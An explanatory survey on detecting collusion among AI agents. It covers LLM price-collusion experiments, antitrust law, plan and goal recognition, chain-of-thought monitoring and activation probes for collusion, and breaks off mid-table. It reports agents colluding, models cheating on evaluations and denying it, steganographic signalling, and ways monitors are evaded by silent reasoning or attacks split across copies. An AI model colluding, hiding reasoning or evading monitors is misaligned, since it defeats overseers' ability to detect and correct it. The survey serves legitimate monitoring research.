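Language models reach high prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy saw up to 100 periods of past prices and wrote plans and insights for its next call. Its prompt instructed it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. It could not send messages and was not told that its rival was a computer.

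Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts the researchers compared. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to almost monopoly profits. The other, which pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales, led to lower prices. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly with the first prompt in February 2026, charging 1.79 on average.

To test whether the written plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Erasing the insights cannot explain changes in both directions, so the content of the plan mattered. This is good evidence that the agents used their notes, but the effect is small, and the test doesn't show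 that the rival would have started a price war.

The researchers looked for evidence of punishment by running a regression on ordinary play. With the profit prompt, a rival's price one unit lower was associated with a price 0.10 lower in the next period, compared with 0.02 for the other prompt. A seller that follows the market would produce the same pattern. The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Prices barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The agents could still have been weighing future punishment, because the prompt didn't say how much to discount the future, and a discount factor of 0.9 would still have been far above 5/9.

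More recent work forces language models to deviate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) clones the market and both agents several times in each session. In the clone, one firm either charges the price that would earn it the most in that period or cuts its own price by 10%. The original and the clone then run for up to six more periods with the same random seeds, so chance is less likely to explain a difference between them. The study counts the rival's response as punishment if it is significant and the deviation does not pay. If the rival responds but the most profitable deviation still pays, the study counts the response as weak.

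This clearly improves on regression, and the distinction is useful because a response that costs the deviator little will not deter anyone. However, den Boer and colleagues' seller 1 would meet the criterion for punishment, so experimenters should force each firm to deviate in turn. Six periods are enough to detect a quick price war but would miss a delayed response, and delayed responses matter more for groups that plan over days.

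Each seller is pursuing its own profit, so even genuine punishment is not quite a joint plan. The sellers resemble Bratman's stranger on Fifth Avenue, who responds to the two friends without sharing their aim. Agents with a common goal should instead respond to a forced deviation by covering for the partner or repairing the plan. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test which responses would count as evidence of teamwork and which as evidence of a cartel.

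### Agreement and parallel conduct in law

Competition law depends on whether sellers agreed. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't reach a full agreement. Neither rule prohibits parallel conduct, in which sellers only watch each other's prices and adapt.

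The US Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. It added in *Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit cannot proceed on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy alone. American courts look for "plus factors", such as messages between competitors, a motive to conspire, or actions that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove concerted action only if there is no other plausible explanation.

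A successful forced price cut would therefore convince many economists, but not a court, that the sellers are colluding. It shows that one seller's strategy depends on the other's, and sellers can learn such strategies without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues warn that this kind of collusion would escape current policy, which usually targets explicit agreements. Language models may leave more evidence. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Courts usually look for messages of that kind.

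The decision to use an algorithm can also be evidence of an agreement. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that competitors in the Q-learning experiments start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, and argues that such synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel. Competitors may also buy their pricing software from the same supplier, which has led to private lawsuits in the United States. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) proposes a test of whether firms adopted the software as part of an unlawful agreement.

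Evaluators of AI agents can require, as courts do, evidence that rules out independent action. But they should not emphasize communication the way courts do, because an orchestrator or developer can have a joint plan for agents that never message each other.

### Side effects, suspicion and robust habits

Forcing an agent's action also changes what the agents infer about each other and themselves. A Q-learning algorithm responds only to last period's prices, but a language model may infer that a partner behaving oddly is broken or has been taken over by an attacker, and respond to that instead. The deviating agent's history will also contain an action it didn't choose, and it may invent a reason for that action and continue in the same direction. To check whether partners are reacting to the oddness of a deviation rather than to damage to a plan, experimenters can also force harmless deviations,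 such as swapping the order of two independent steps, and see whether partners react just as strongly.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested, and they sometimes say so in their reasoning. A model that suspects a test may stop coordinating, or may coordinate more openly because it thinks the experimenter wants teamwork. If a group shows no sign of a plan during a test, that is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves in normal use. Evaluators can supplement tests by comparing the group's behaviour before and after real accidents, such as server failures, late messages and cancelled jobs, which agents have less reason to see as tests. But accidents don't happen at random, and the cause of a server failure may also affect the agents directly.

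An experimenter can clone a group that trades in a simulated market, but not a working group that deals with websites, customers and other companies' agents, because those cannot be copied. Running many copies of a hundred agents for several days would also be very expensive. An experimenter who alters a single run has to judge the result against ordinary variation between runs, which can be large for language models.

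The hardest problem is telling a repaired plan from a robust habit. In 92% of sessions, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms returned to their usual prices from any possible starting pair of prices. By then each algorithm was only looking up prices in a finished table, so any foresight came from the training and not from a calculation at the time. Comparing algorithms trained with different discount factors doesn't test for such a calculation, because it shows how patience affects what they learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) reports that algorithms that took no account of their rivals' actions still learned to punish themselves after deviating. An observer who watched only the market price could mistake this for a response by the rival.

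Language-model agents can have similar habits. An agent that has learned to recreate any missing file will repair another agent's work without knowing what the file is for. To distinguish this habit from planning, an experimenter can make the usual repair useless to the goal. For example, the experimenter could delete the file in two copies of the group and tell only one copy that the job has been cancelled. If the agents recreate the file in both copies, they are probably following a habit. In a pricing experiment, the experimenter could announce, along with the forced price cut, that the market will close after the next period. A seller that punishes to protect future profits then has no reason to start a price war, but a seller with a fixed response will start one anyway.

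## Inferring a shared goal and plan from observed actions

An investigator who arrives after the event has to infer the agents' goal from a log of their actions, because it is too late to force any agent to deviate. Researchers call this plan recognition. According to *Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023), psychologists and AI researchers first posed the problem in the 1970s to test theories of how people understand one another's actions.

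One family of methods compares the log with a library of known plans. Suppose the library holds two plans for a smith, one for a knife and one for a horseshoe, and both begin with heating the forge. The observer can't tell which plan the smith is following until the smith bends the bar. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) notes that a single action usually serves several goals, so the observer needs a sequence of actions.

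Other methods replace the library with a planning program. The observer describes the possible goals and the effects of each action, and the program finds the goals for which the observed actions would be part of a sensible plan. These methods can recognise plans that nobody wrote down beforehand, which matters for AI agents because the plan an investigator most wants to find may be new. They are also slower, and Rieffer-Champlin reports that two of them ran out of time more often as the tests included more agents and actions.

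### Working backwards from rational action

Bayesian inverse planning turns the second approach into a calculation of probabilities. The observer assumes that an agent tends to choose actions that advance its goal, works out how likely each observed action would be under each possible goal, and applies Bayes' rule. If $g$ is a goal, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the agent's action, then

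$$P(g \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g), \qquad P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}.$$

Here $P(g)$ is the prior probability of goal $g$, before the observer has seen anything. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ for an agent that then pursues $g$ as well as it can. $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent picks the best action. An agent with a $\beta$ of zero acts at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always picks the best action.

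Suppose a robot stands between a workshop to the north and a store to the south, and each step costs it 1. If it is heading for the workshop, a step north shortens the remaining trip by one step and a step south lengthens it by one, so the values of the two moves differ by 2. With a $\beta$ of 1, the robot goes north with probability 0.88 if it is heading for the workshop and 0.12 if it is heading for the store. If the two goals were equally likely at first, one step north makes the workshop about 7 times as likely as the store, and two steps make it about 55 times as likely.

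The robot may also be walking north because it wrongly believes the store is there. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) accounts for this by inferring the agent's beliefs along with its goal. The drawback is that more combinations of belief and goal can explain the same steps.

### Who is on which team

With several agents, the observer also has to work out which agents are working together. Four agents can divide into teams in 15 ways and ten agents in 115,975 ways. Each team may have any of several goals, and agents may change teams during the task.

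Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, were the first to work out how hard it is to infer team plans from a log of observed actions. They write the log as a table with a row for each time step and a column for each agent. Each team plan in the observer's library is a smaller table. The observer must choose plans that together cover every cell of the log exactly once, and prefers the choice with the highest total value. In their example, agents 1 and 2 form a team for the first of four steps, agent 4 joins them for the other three, and agent 3 works alone throughout.

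For one agent and a library that lists every plan in full, a computer can solve the problem in time that grows only moderately with the library's size. For several agents, the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but every known general method of finding one can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. It stays NP-complete even if every plan in the library is for a team of three.

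*The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) shows that multi-agent plan recognition is tractable for any fixed number of agents, but NP-complete if the number can grow, even when the log covers a single time step. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives fast methods for some cases in which teams keep the same members, such as teams of at most two. The problem becomes hard again when agents change teams, and it is hard even for one agent that switches back and forth between activities, and groups of AI agents often do both.

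These are worst-case results, and a particular log may be much easier. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* reports that, in a block-stacking test, its planner had to produce about 1.05 plans per goal at each step for teams, compared with 0.56 for single agents. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) infer a team's progress from its members' messages. They consider only explanations in which the members agree on what they are doing, so the number of explanations grows in proportion to the size of the plan library. This shortcut is reasonable for monitoring a known team, but an evaluator who doesn't know whether the agents are a team can't use it, because it assumes that they are.

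The most recent method has a similar blind spot. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, watched four trained agents work in two pairs, each pair stacking its own seven blocks. There were six ways to assign the agents and 1,092 possible stacks for each pair, which makes

$$6 \times 1{,}092^2 = 7{,}154{,}784$$

explanations at every step. Their program skips any assignment whose best possible score is already too low. By the last step it had to build only ten complete explanations, and it reached the same answer as an exhaustive search in less than half the time.

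When the agents made no random moves, the program identified the pairs after an average of 1.6 of the 7 steps, but the goals only after 6.4. The pairs were probably easy to identify because each had its own blocks. A monitor that identified goals this late would have little time to intervene. The program also assumes that the agents form two pairs, so it cannot detect when no agents are working together.

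### Cooks and hunters

Agents can use the same kind of inference to coordinate. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built agents that prepare meals in a small simulated kitchen without sending messages. Under their method, Bayesian Delegation, each agent assigns a probability to every possible allocation of agents to sub-tasks. Two cooks with two sub-tasks have four possible allocations, since they can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one. Each agent at first favours allocations whose sub-tasks can be finished quickly, then updates the probabilities by inverse planning as it watches the others, and acts on the most likely allocation.

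Pairs of these agents needed an average of 35 steps per recipe across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Greedy agents, which ignored what the others were doing, needed 71. But agents that started with the same probabilities and never updated them needed only 38, so in pairs most of the benefit came from sensible starting probabilities. Watching the others helped more in teams of three, which needed 35 steps with updating and 41 without.

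Each agent bases its inference only on what everyone can see, so an outside observer with a full log could make the same calculation. Wang and colleagues asked 45 people to watch six scenes and judge which sub-task each cook was working on. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements more closely than any of the four simpler models did. However, the method considers only sub-tasks that could start immediately, so it can infer that one cook is chopping the tomato and the other the lettuce, but not that they have planned the next three courses.

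In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) inferred which agents, if any, were working as a team. Three hunters moved around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag took at least two hunters, who split 20 points. In each candidate explanation, a hunter either made the best response to the others or played its part in a plan that a single mind controlling the whole team would choose. The method scored each explanation by how well it predicted the hunters' moves.

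The program's inferences were close to those of 37 people who watched the same nine scenes. Both often identified a team from a single move, before anyone had caught anything. In one scene, hunter A seemed to be following B towards a stag, then turned back for a hare, and this one move changed the verdict. In another, people concluded sooner than the program did that two hunters were cooperating. The program had started with all explanations equally likely, and giving cooperation a higher prior made its inferences more like people's. A human investigator may therefore be too quick to conclude that agents are working as a team.

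Shum and colleagues say that their calculations scale poorly with the number of agents. Hunters who want a stag have to converge on it, so a much simpler rule, such as checking whether agents move closer together, might have done nearly as well. Agents that share a filesystem don't show this visible sign of a shared goal.

### Language-model agents as observers and as suspects

Little of this work has been applied to groups of language-model agents. As of December 2026, no published study seems to infer both the teams in such a group and their shared goals from a log. Goel and colleagues' work on Overcooked is close, but their agents infer what a partner is doing to cooperate with it.

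Researchers have done more work with language models as observers. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), models read a list of actions and choose among possible goals. In one case, a model that had seen an agent put down a single block judged all the goals equally likely. After three actions that put block C on A and A on S, a model picked the goal containing that stack. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model only proposes 20 hypotheses about a woman's taste in food and estimates how likely each of six actions would be under each hypothesis. A program then applies Bayes' rule. This method gave a probability of 37% to two hypotheses that matched her real preferences, compared with 5% when the model guessed directly.

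An evaluator could adapt this to groups by having a model propose teams and goals. The likelihoods would be the weak point, because nobody can calculate $Q_g$ for an agent that writes code and sends emails, and a model's estimate may be poor. But the evaluator can measure the likelihood under one rival explanation, that the agents' choices match without coordination, by putting separate copies of their model in the same situation many times, with nobody to coordinate with, and counting how often their choices match.

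### Three explanations for one match

Suppose two agents built on the same model are doing separate jobs for a company that has twenty backup servers, and both store their files on server 7. They may have a joint plan, or a common cause such as a shared habit may have led both of them there. If they chose independently and at random, the second had a 1 in 20 chance of matching the first. The evaluator multiplies each prior by the probability of a match under that explanation, then divides by the total, 0.20:

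| Explanation | Prior | Probability of a match | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Common cause | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Independence | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The match makes a joint plan two and a half times as likely as before, but a common cause is still more than twice as likely as a plan. A match is almost equally probable under both explanations (0.5 and 0.4), so it is mainly evidence against the agents acting independently.

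Seeing the same match again would add little evidence, because a habit that sent both agents to server 7 on Monday will send them there on Tuesday too. The formula multiplies probabilities only because it assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation. If the evaluator wrongly treated ten more matches as independent, each would multiply the odds in favour of a joint plan by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Together they would multiply the odds by about 9 and make a joint plan look nearly four times as likely as a common cause.

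The evaluator needs an observation that the two explanations predict differently. Suppose server 7 rejects the first agent's files but would still accept the second's, and the first agent moves to server 12. If they have a joint plan that requires a common server, the second will probably follow, say with probability 0.6. Under a common cause or independence, it has no reason to move, and the evaluator might allow a probability of 0.05. If the second agent does move to server 12, the products are

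$$0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15, \qquad 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.03, \qquad 0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.0075.$$

The probability of a joint plan is now 0.80, with 0.16 for a common cause and 0.04 for independence. If the second agent stays on server 7, the probability of a joint plan falls only to about 0.12, because agents with a plan might not have noticed the problem or might not need to share a server. The evaluator also has to check that the second agent had not seen a public notice about the fault, since that would be another common cause.

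An observer may not have to wait for such an accident. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes active goal recognition, in which the observer chooses actions to help tell the possible goals apart. Here the evaluator could block the first agent's access to server 7.

The priors matter as much as the evidence. An evaluator who started with a probability of 0.3 for a joint plan and 0.1 for a common cause would raise the joint plan to 0.68 after the first match alone. Nobody knows how often groups of AI agents form joint plans unasked, so evaluators should report the result for several priors. The calculation divides all the probability among the listed explanations. If a person told both agents to use server 7 and the list omits that possibility, the probability it should have received goes to the other explanations.

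### The same actions from different horizons

An observer who is sure that an agent has a goal may still be unable to tell what the goal is and how far ahead it lies. Suppose an agent spends Monday cleaning data instead of doing another job worth 5 to it. The agent may want only the report that the clean data will make possible on Friday, which is worth 10 to it, and discount each day by a factor of 0.9. The report is then worth $10 \times 0.9^4 \approx 6.6$ to it on Monday, more than the other job. Alternatively, the agent may value clean data in itself at 6.6 and give no weight to anything after Monday. It would clean the data in either case, and watching it do so for longer would not show which explanation is correct.

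Changing the circumstances can distinguish a patient agent from a short-sighted one. If the report is postponed by ten days, it is worth only $10 \times 0.9^{14} \approx 2.3$ on Monday, so the patient agent takes the other job while the short-sighted one keeps cleaning. The lookahead tests that change a distant payoff use the same logic.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Most methods assume that the observer knows the agent's discount factor. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents that weigh the future in other ways. They show that in almost any environment, every reward function has a counterpart that produces exactly the same behaviour in the observed agent but calls for different behaviour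 from an agent that weighs the future differently. Even unlimited data on the observed agent would not distinguish the two. An evaluator who inferred a group's apparent goal from its short jobs therefore could not safely predict what a more patient group would do with the same goal.

Their example of a gym shows how an agent can also abandon a plan without changing its goal. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 a step later, and the benefit, worth 30, comes a step after that. The agent divides a payoff $t$ steps away by $1+t$, a pattern that fits human choices well. At the start the whole plan is worth

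$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so the agent joins. One step later, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and it goes home. An observer who saw only the wasted membership might conclude that the agent had no longer-term goal or had been given a new one.

More varied evidence narrows the range of goals that could explain the observed behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that, for a standard model of slightly random behaviour, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The observer has to know the discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied several agents with the same reward function but different, unknown discount factors.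 In a toy problem with two agents, every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with some reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors fitted.

A group's goal could therefore be easier to infer than a single agent's, but only under conditions that AI groups may not meet. Yao and colleagues assume that the agents share a goal, whereas an evaluator looking for a joint plan is trying to find out whether they do. Their method also depends on the agents having different horizons. A hundred copies of one model with the same prompt probably weigh the future in much the same way, so observing all of them may reveal little more than observing one.

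### Measuring goal-directedness

An evaluator may want to know how strongly a system pursues any goal at all before asking which one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build a measure on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it. For a goal $U$, they consider agents that pursue $U$ with every possible level of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. They take the agent that best predicts the observed behaviour and measure how much better it predicts than chance. In the simplest settings, with $\pi$ for the observed policy and $\pi_\beta$ for an agent of skill $\beta$, the score is

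$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \text{what the agent sees}) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right],$$

where the sum runs over the decisions $D$ and $n_D$ is the number of options in each. A mouse that always goes left or right towards its cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. One that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese.

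Under this measure, an agent is at least as goal-directed towards an earlier state of the world as towards later events if its actions affect those events only through that state. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. An evaluator can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the later events. But a high score for tomorrow does not show whether the agent is goal-directed towards next week.

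The measure extends to a group because the decisions in the sum can belong to different agents. But a high group score is not evidence of a shared goal unless that goal predicts the decisions better than the best set of private goals. Suppose one agent always searches the north folder and another always searches the south folder. The goal of covering both folders predicts their choices perfectly, for a score of $2\log 2$. Two private goals, one agent preferring north and the other south, also predict them perfectly and give the same score.

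The comparison is more informative if the first agent chooses a folder at random and the second, which can see the choice, always takes the other one. A fixed preference for north or south then predicts the second agent's choices no better than chance. The goal of covering both folders predicts them better, but so does a private goal of avoiding the first agent. To rule out the private goal, the evaluator would need a situation where avoiding the partner and helping it require different actions.

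MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on one simulated agent in a grid of 40 squares and warn that larger problems may be intractable. Calculating it also requires running other policies in the same environment, so an investigator who has only a log cannot do it. The score depends on the variables the evaluator chooses, and a group pursuing a goal that those variables don't capture could score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest including a neural network's internal states among the variables, so that the measure would no longer rely on behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from behaviour and internal states for language-model agents.

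## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activations

Because the same actions can serve many goals, evaluators also study the reasoning agents write before they act and the internal activations of their models. Either source can reveal a plan before the agents carry it out. But a written reason, or a high score from a probe, may have little connection to what caused an agent to act.

### What agents write about their plans

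An agent can use its chain of thought to state a goal, assign jobs to teammates and plan what to do if one of them fails, as Gemini did in some of its notes and messages in ALEM. This reasoning can also help distinguish between explanations that predict the same action. If two agents store their files on server 7, writing "the other agent will look for them there" suggests a joint plan, while "server 7 is the usual choice" suggests a habit. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued for monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

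The case for using written reasoning as evidence depends on how closely the text is connected to the behaviour. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this connection using a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$. Reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning, $P \to C \to A$. If the prompt influences the answer directly, $P \to A$, the model did not need the reasoning, even if it looks sensible and matches the answer.

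Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. In Anthropic's tests of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

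Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and adds cases where the reasoning omits an important part of the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps and correct it without saying so. Written reasoning can also omit what a monitor is looking for. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, often without writing any reasoning about it. They admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when AISI asked them afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

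Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this and notes that models may keep writing long after settling on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that a model's dependence on its written steps varies with the difficulty of the computation and the model's training, but not with its size. These findings are encouraging for anyone looking for long plans, because an agent cannot carry a three-day schedule from one call to the next unless it writes something down.

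An agent may not have to write much, though. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without any written working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. An agent with this ability could work out several steps of a plan silently and record only a time and a file name. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that allow agents to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they expected.

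A monitor can miss more violations when it is given more text. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many logs the comparison included. A plausible explanation may have led the monitor to dismiss actions that looked suspicious on their own. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions did not show, so an evaluator should test a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

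### Plans that appear in no single transcript

An agent's written reasoning, even if perfectly faithful, covers only what that agent is thinking about. If each agent knows only its own stage of the work, like the four agents that move a company's database, the plan may be visible only in how the stages fit together.

Weak clues in several transcripts can together be strong evidence of a joint plan. Suppose a monitor reads ten transcripts, and each is 1.5 times as likely if the agents have a joint plan as if they don't. No single transcript would justify an alarm, but together they multiply the odds of a plan by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, provided the clues are independent both when there is a plan and when there isn't. This calculation also requires knowing which ten transcripts belong together. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten agents from a hundred, and some of those combinations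 will look suspicious by chance. In 2026, Makins and colleagues tested this problem with an attack divided among several copies of a model. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

An investigator can collect all the transcripts after an incident, as investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face. But if the agents never wrote down why their jobs fitted together, the transcripts won't contain the reason, and the agents' activations may be the only other place to look.

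### Probes and the AUROC score

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, the activations. A probe multiplies every number $h_k$ in such a list by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$s = b + \sum_k w_k h_k.$$

To train a probe for lying, researchers record activations while a model lies and while it tells the truth, then choose the weights and the constant $b$ so that $s$ is high for the lies and low for the rest. They then test the probe on new examples. Training uses any difference between the two sets that helps separate them, so if all the lies were in long messages, the probe might detect length rather than lying.

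Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three colluding agents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The colluder scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a colluder and an honest agent, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every colluder above every honest agent gets 1.

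A monitor with a good AUROC can still make a poor alarm, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and an alarm has to use one. Evaluators therefore also report recall, the share of real cases caught, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 groups are colluding, and a monitor catches 38% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct.

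### NARCBench

The first benchmark to apply probes to collusion in groups of language models was NARCBench, from Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. It has three parts, each with groups of four agents:

- In Core, a committee discusses 50 cases from 17 fields and votes on each, for example on which of two patients should get a liver. In half the runs, two members have a secret instruction to steer the vote and a private channel for agreeing how.
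- Transfer contains six other kinds of work, including reviewing code, recommending stocks and writing news, also with and without two colluders.
- In Stego, two blackjack players secretly share information about the cards through ordinary-looking table talk.

Rose and colleagues trained a probe on Core to separate colluding agents from honest ones, then combined information from the four agents in five ways. The simplest takes the highest probe score, which is 3.0 if the scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0. Another subtracts the average of the lower two scores from the average of the higher two, which gives 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6 and suits a group with exactly two colluders. A third feeds the average, spread and similar features of the scores into a classifier. The remaining two use the full activations. One ranks the agents by suspicion and classifies all their activations together, and the other measures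 how similar the agents' activations are.

For Core, the researchers tested the probe on a field that they had left out of its training. For the other two parts, they used the Core probe unchanged. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods:

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
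| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The Stego results are striking because a monitor that reads the public conversation detects collusion poorly there. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples. The Transfer results are much less useful. The best method varies by model, and an evaluator would have to choose one in advance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method caught 38% of the collusion. Detection was harder still in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best AUROC for Qwen3-32B on Transfer was 0.64.

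Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that had not been instructed to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault cut their messages short, so neither could verify anything. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. A model that read the agents' justifications and reflections found that they explicitly stated the collusion in only two of these cases. It is unclear whether the rest were collusion, since poor judgement could also lead an agent to approve work it cannot check. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73.

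### Three pitfalls

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), Mohsin and Rahman argued that the near-perfect scores mostly measure something other than collusion. They built a larger benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Copies of Qwen3-14B played the participants in most of them. Each committee's three to eight members talk for four rounds and then vote.

Monitors can score misleadingly well if they see the outcome of the vote. Researchers count an attempt as successful when all the colluders vote for the option they were supposed to push, and a rule that checks only for such a vote gets an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the rule detects no collusion, and the AUROC of language models that read the discussion falls from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including failed ones. They say that NARCBench scores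 its committees after the vote. The revised NARCBench paper describes readings from the three rounds before the vote in one place and from the final recommendation in another, so it is unclear how far this criticism applies to its latest results.

The most serious pitfall is that a probe can score perfectly on NARCBench by detecting whether an agent has a secret instruction, since every colluder had one and no honest agent did. As a check, Rose and colleagues tested whether a probe could separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it could not. But neither half had a secret instruction, so the check could not reveal this problem.

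Mohsin and Rahman added agents that receive the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along with it. NARCBench's probe could not distinguish these decliners from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They also tested AcMAS, a second published detector, which they had to rebuild. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the decliners.

They then trained a stronger probe with decliners among its honest examples. It separated colluders from decliners perfectly and caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and rescored the same public messages, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Repeats with code reviews and two other models gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.80. The probe also flagged 59% of the attempts in which the colluders had the instruction but never acted on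 it.

To find out whether the activations contain the decision too, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the usual instruction and added that going along was up to them. Of these agents, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate clear joiners from refusers cannot rely on the instruction, because everyone had it. The table compares this decision probe with the stronger instructed one:

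| Test | Stronger probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
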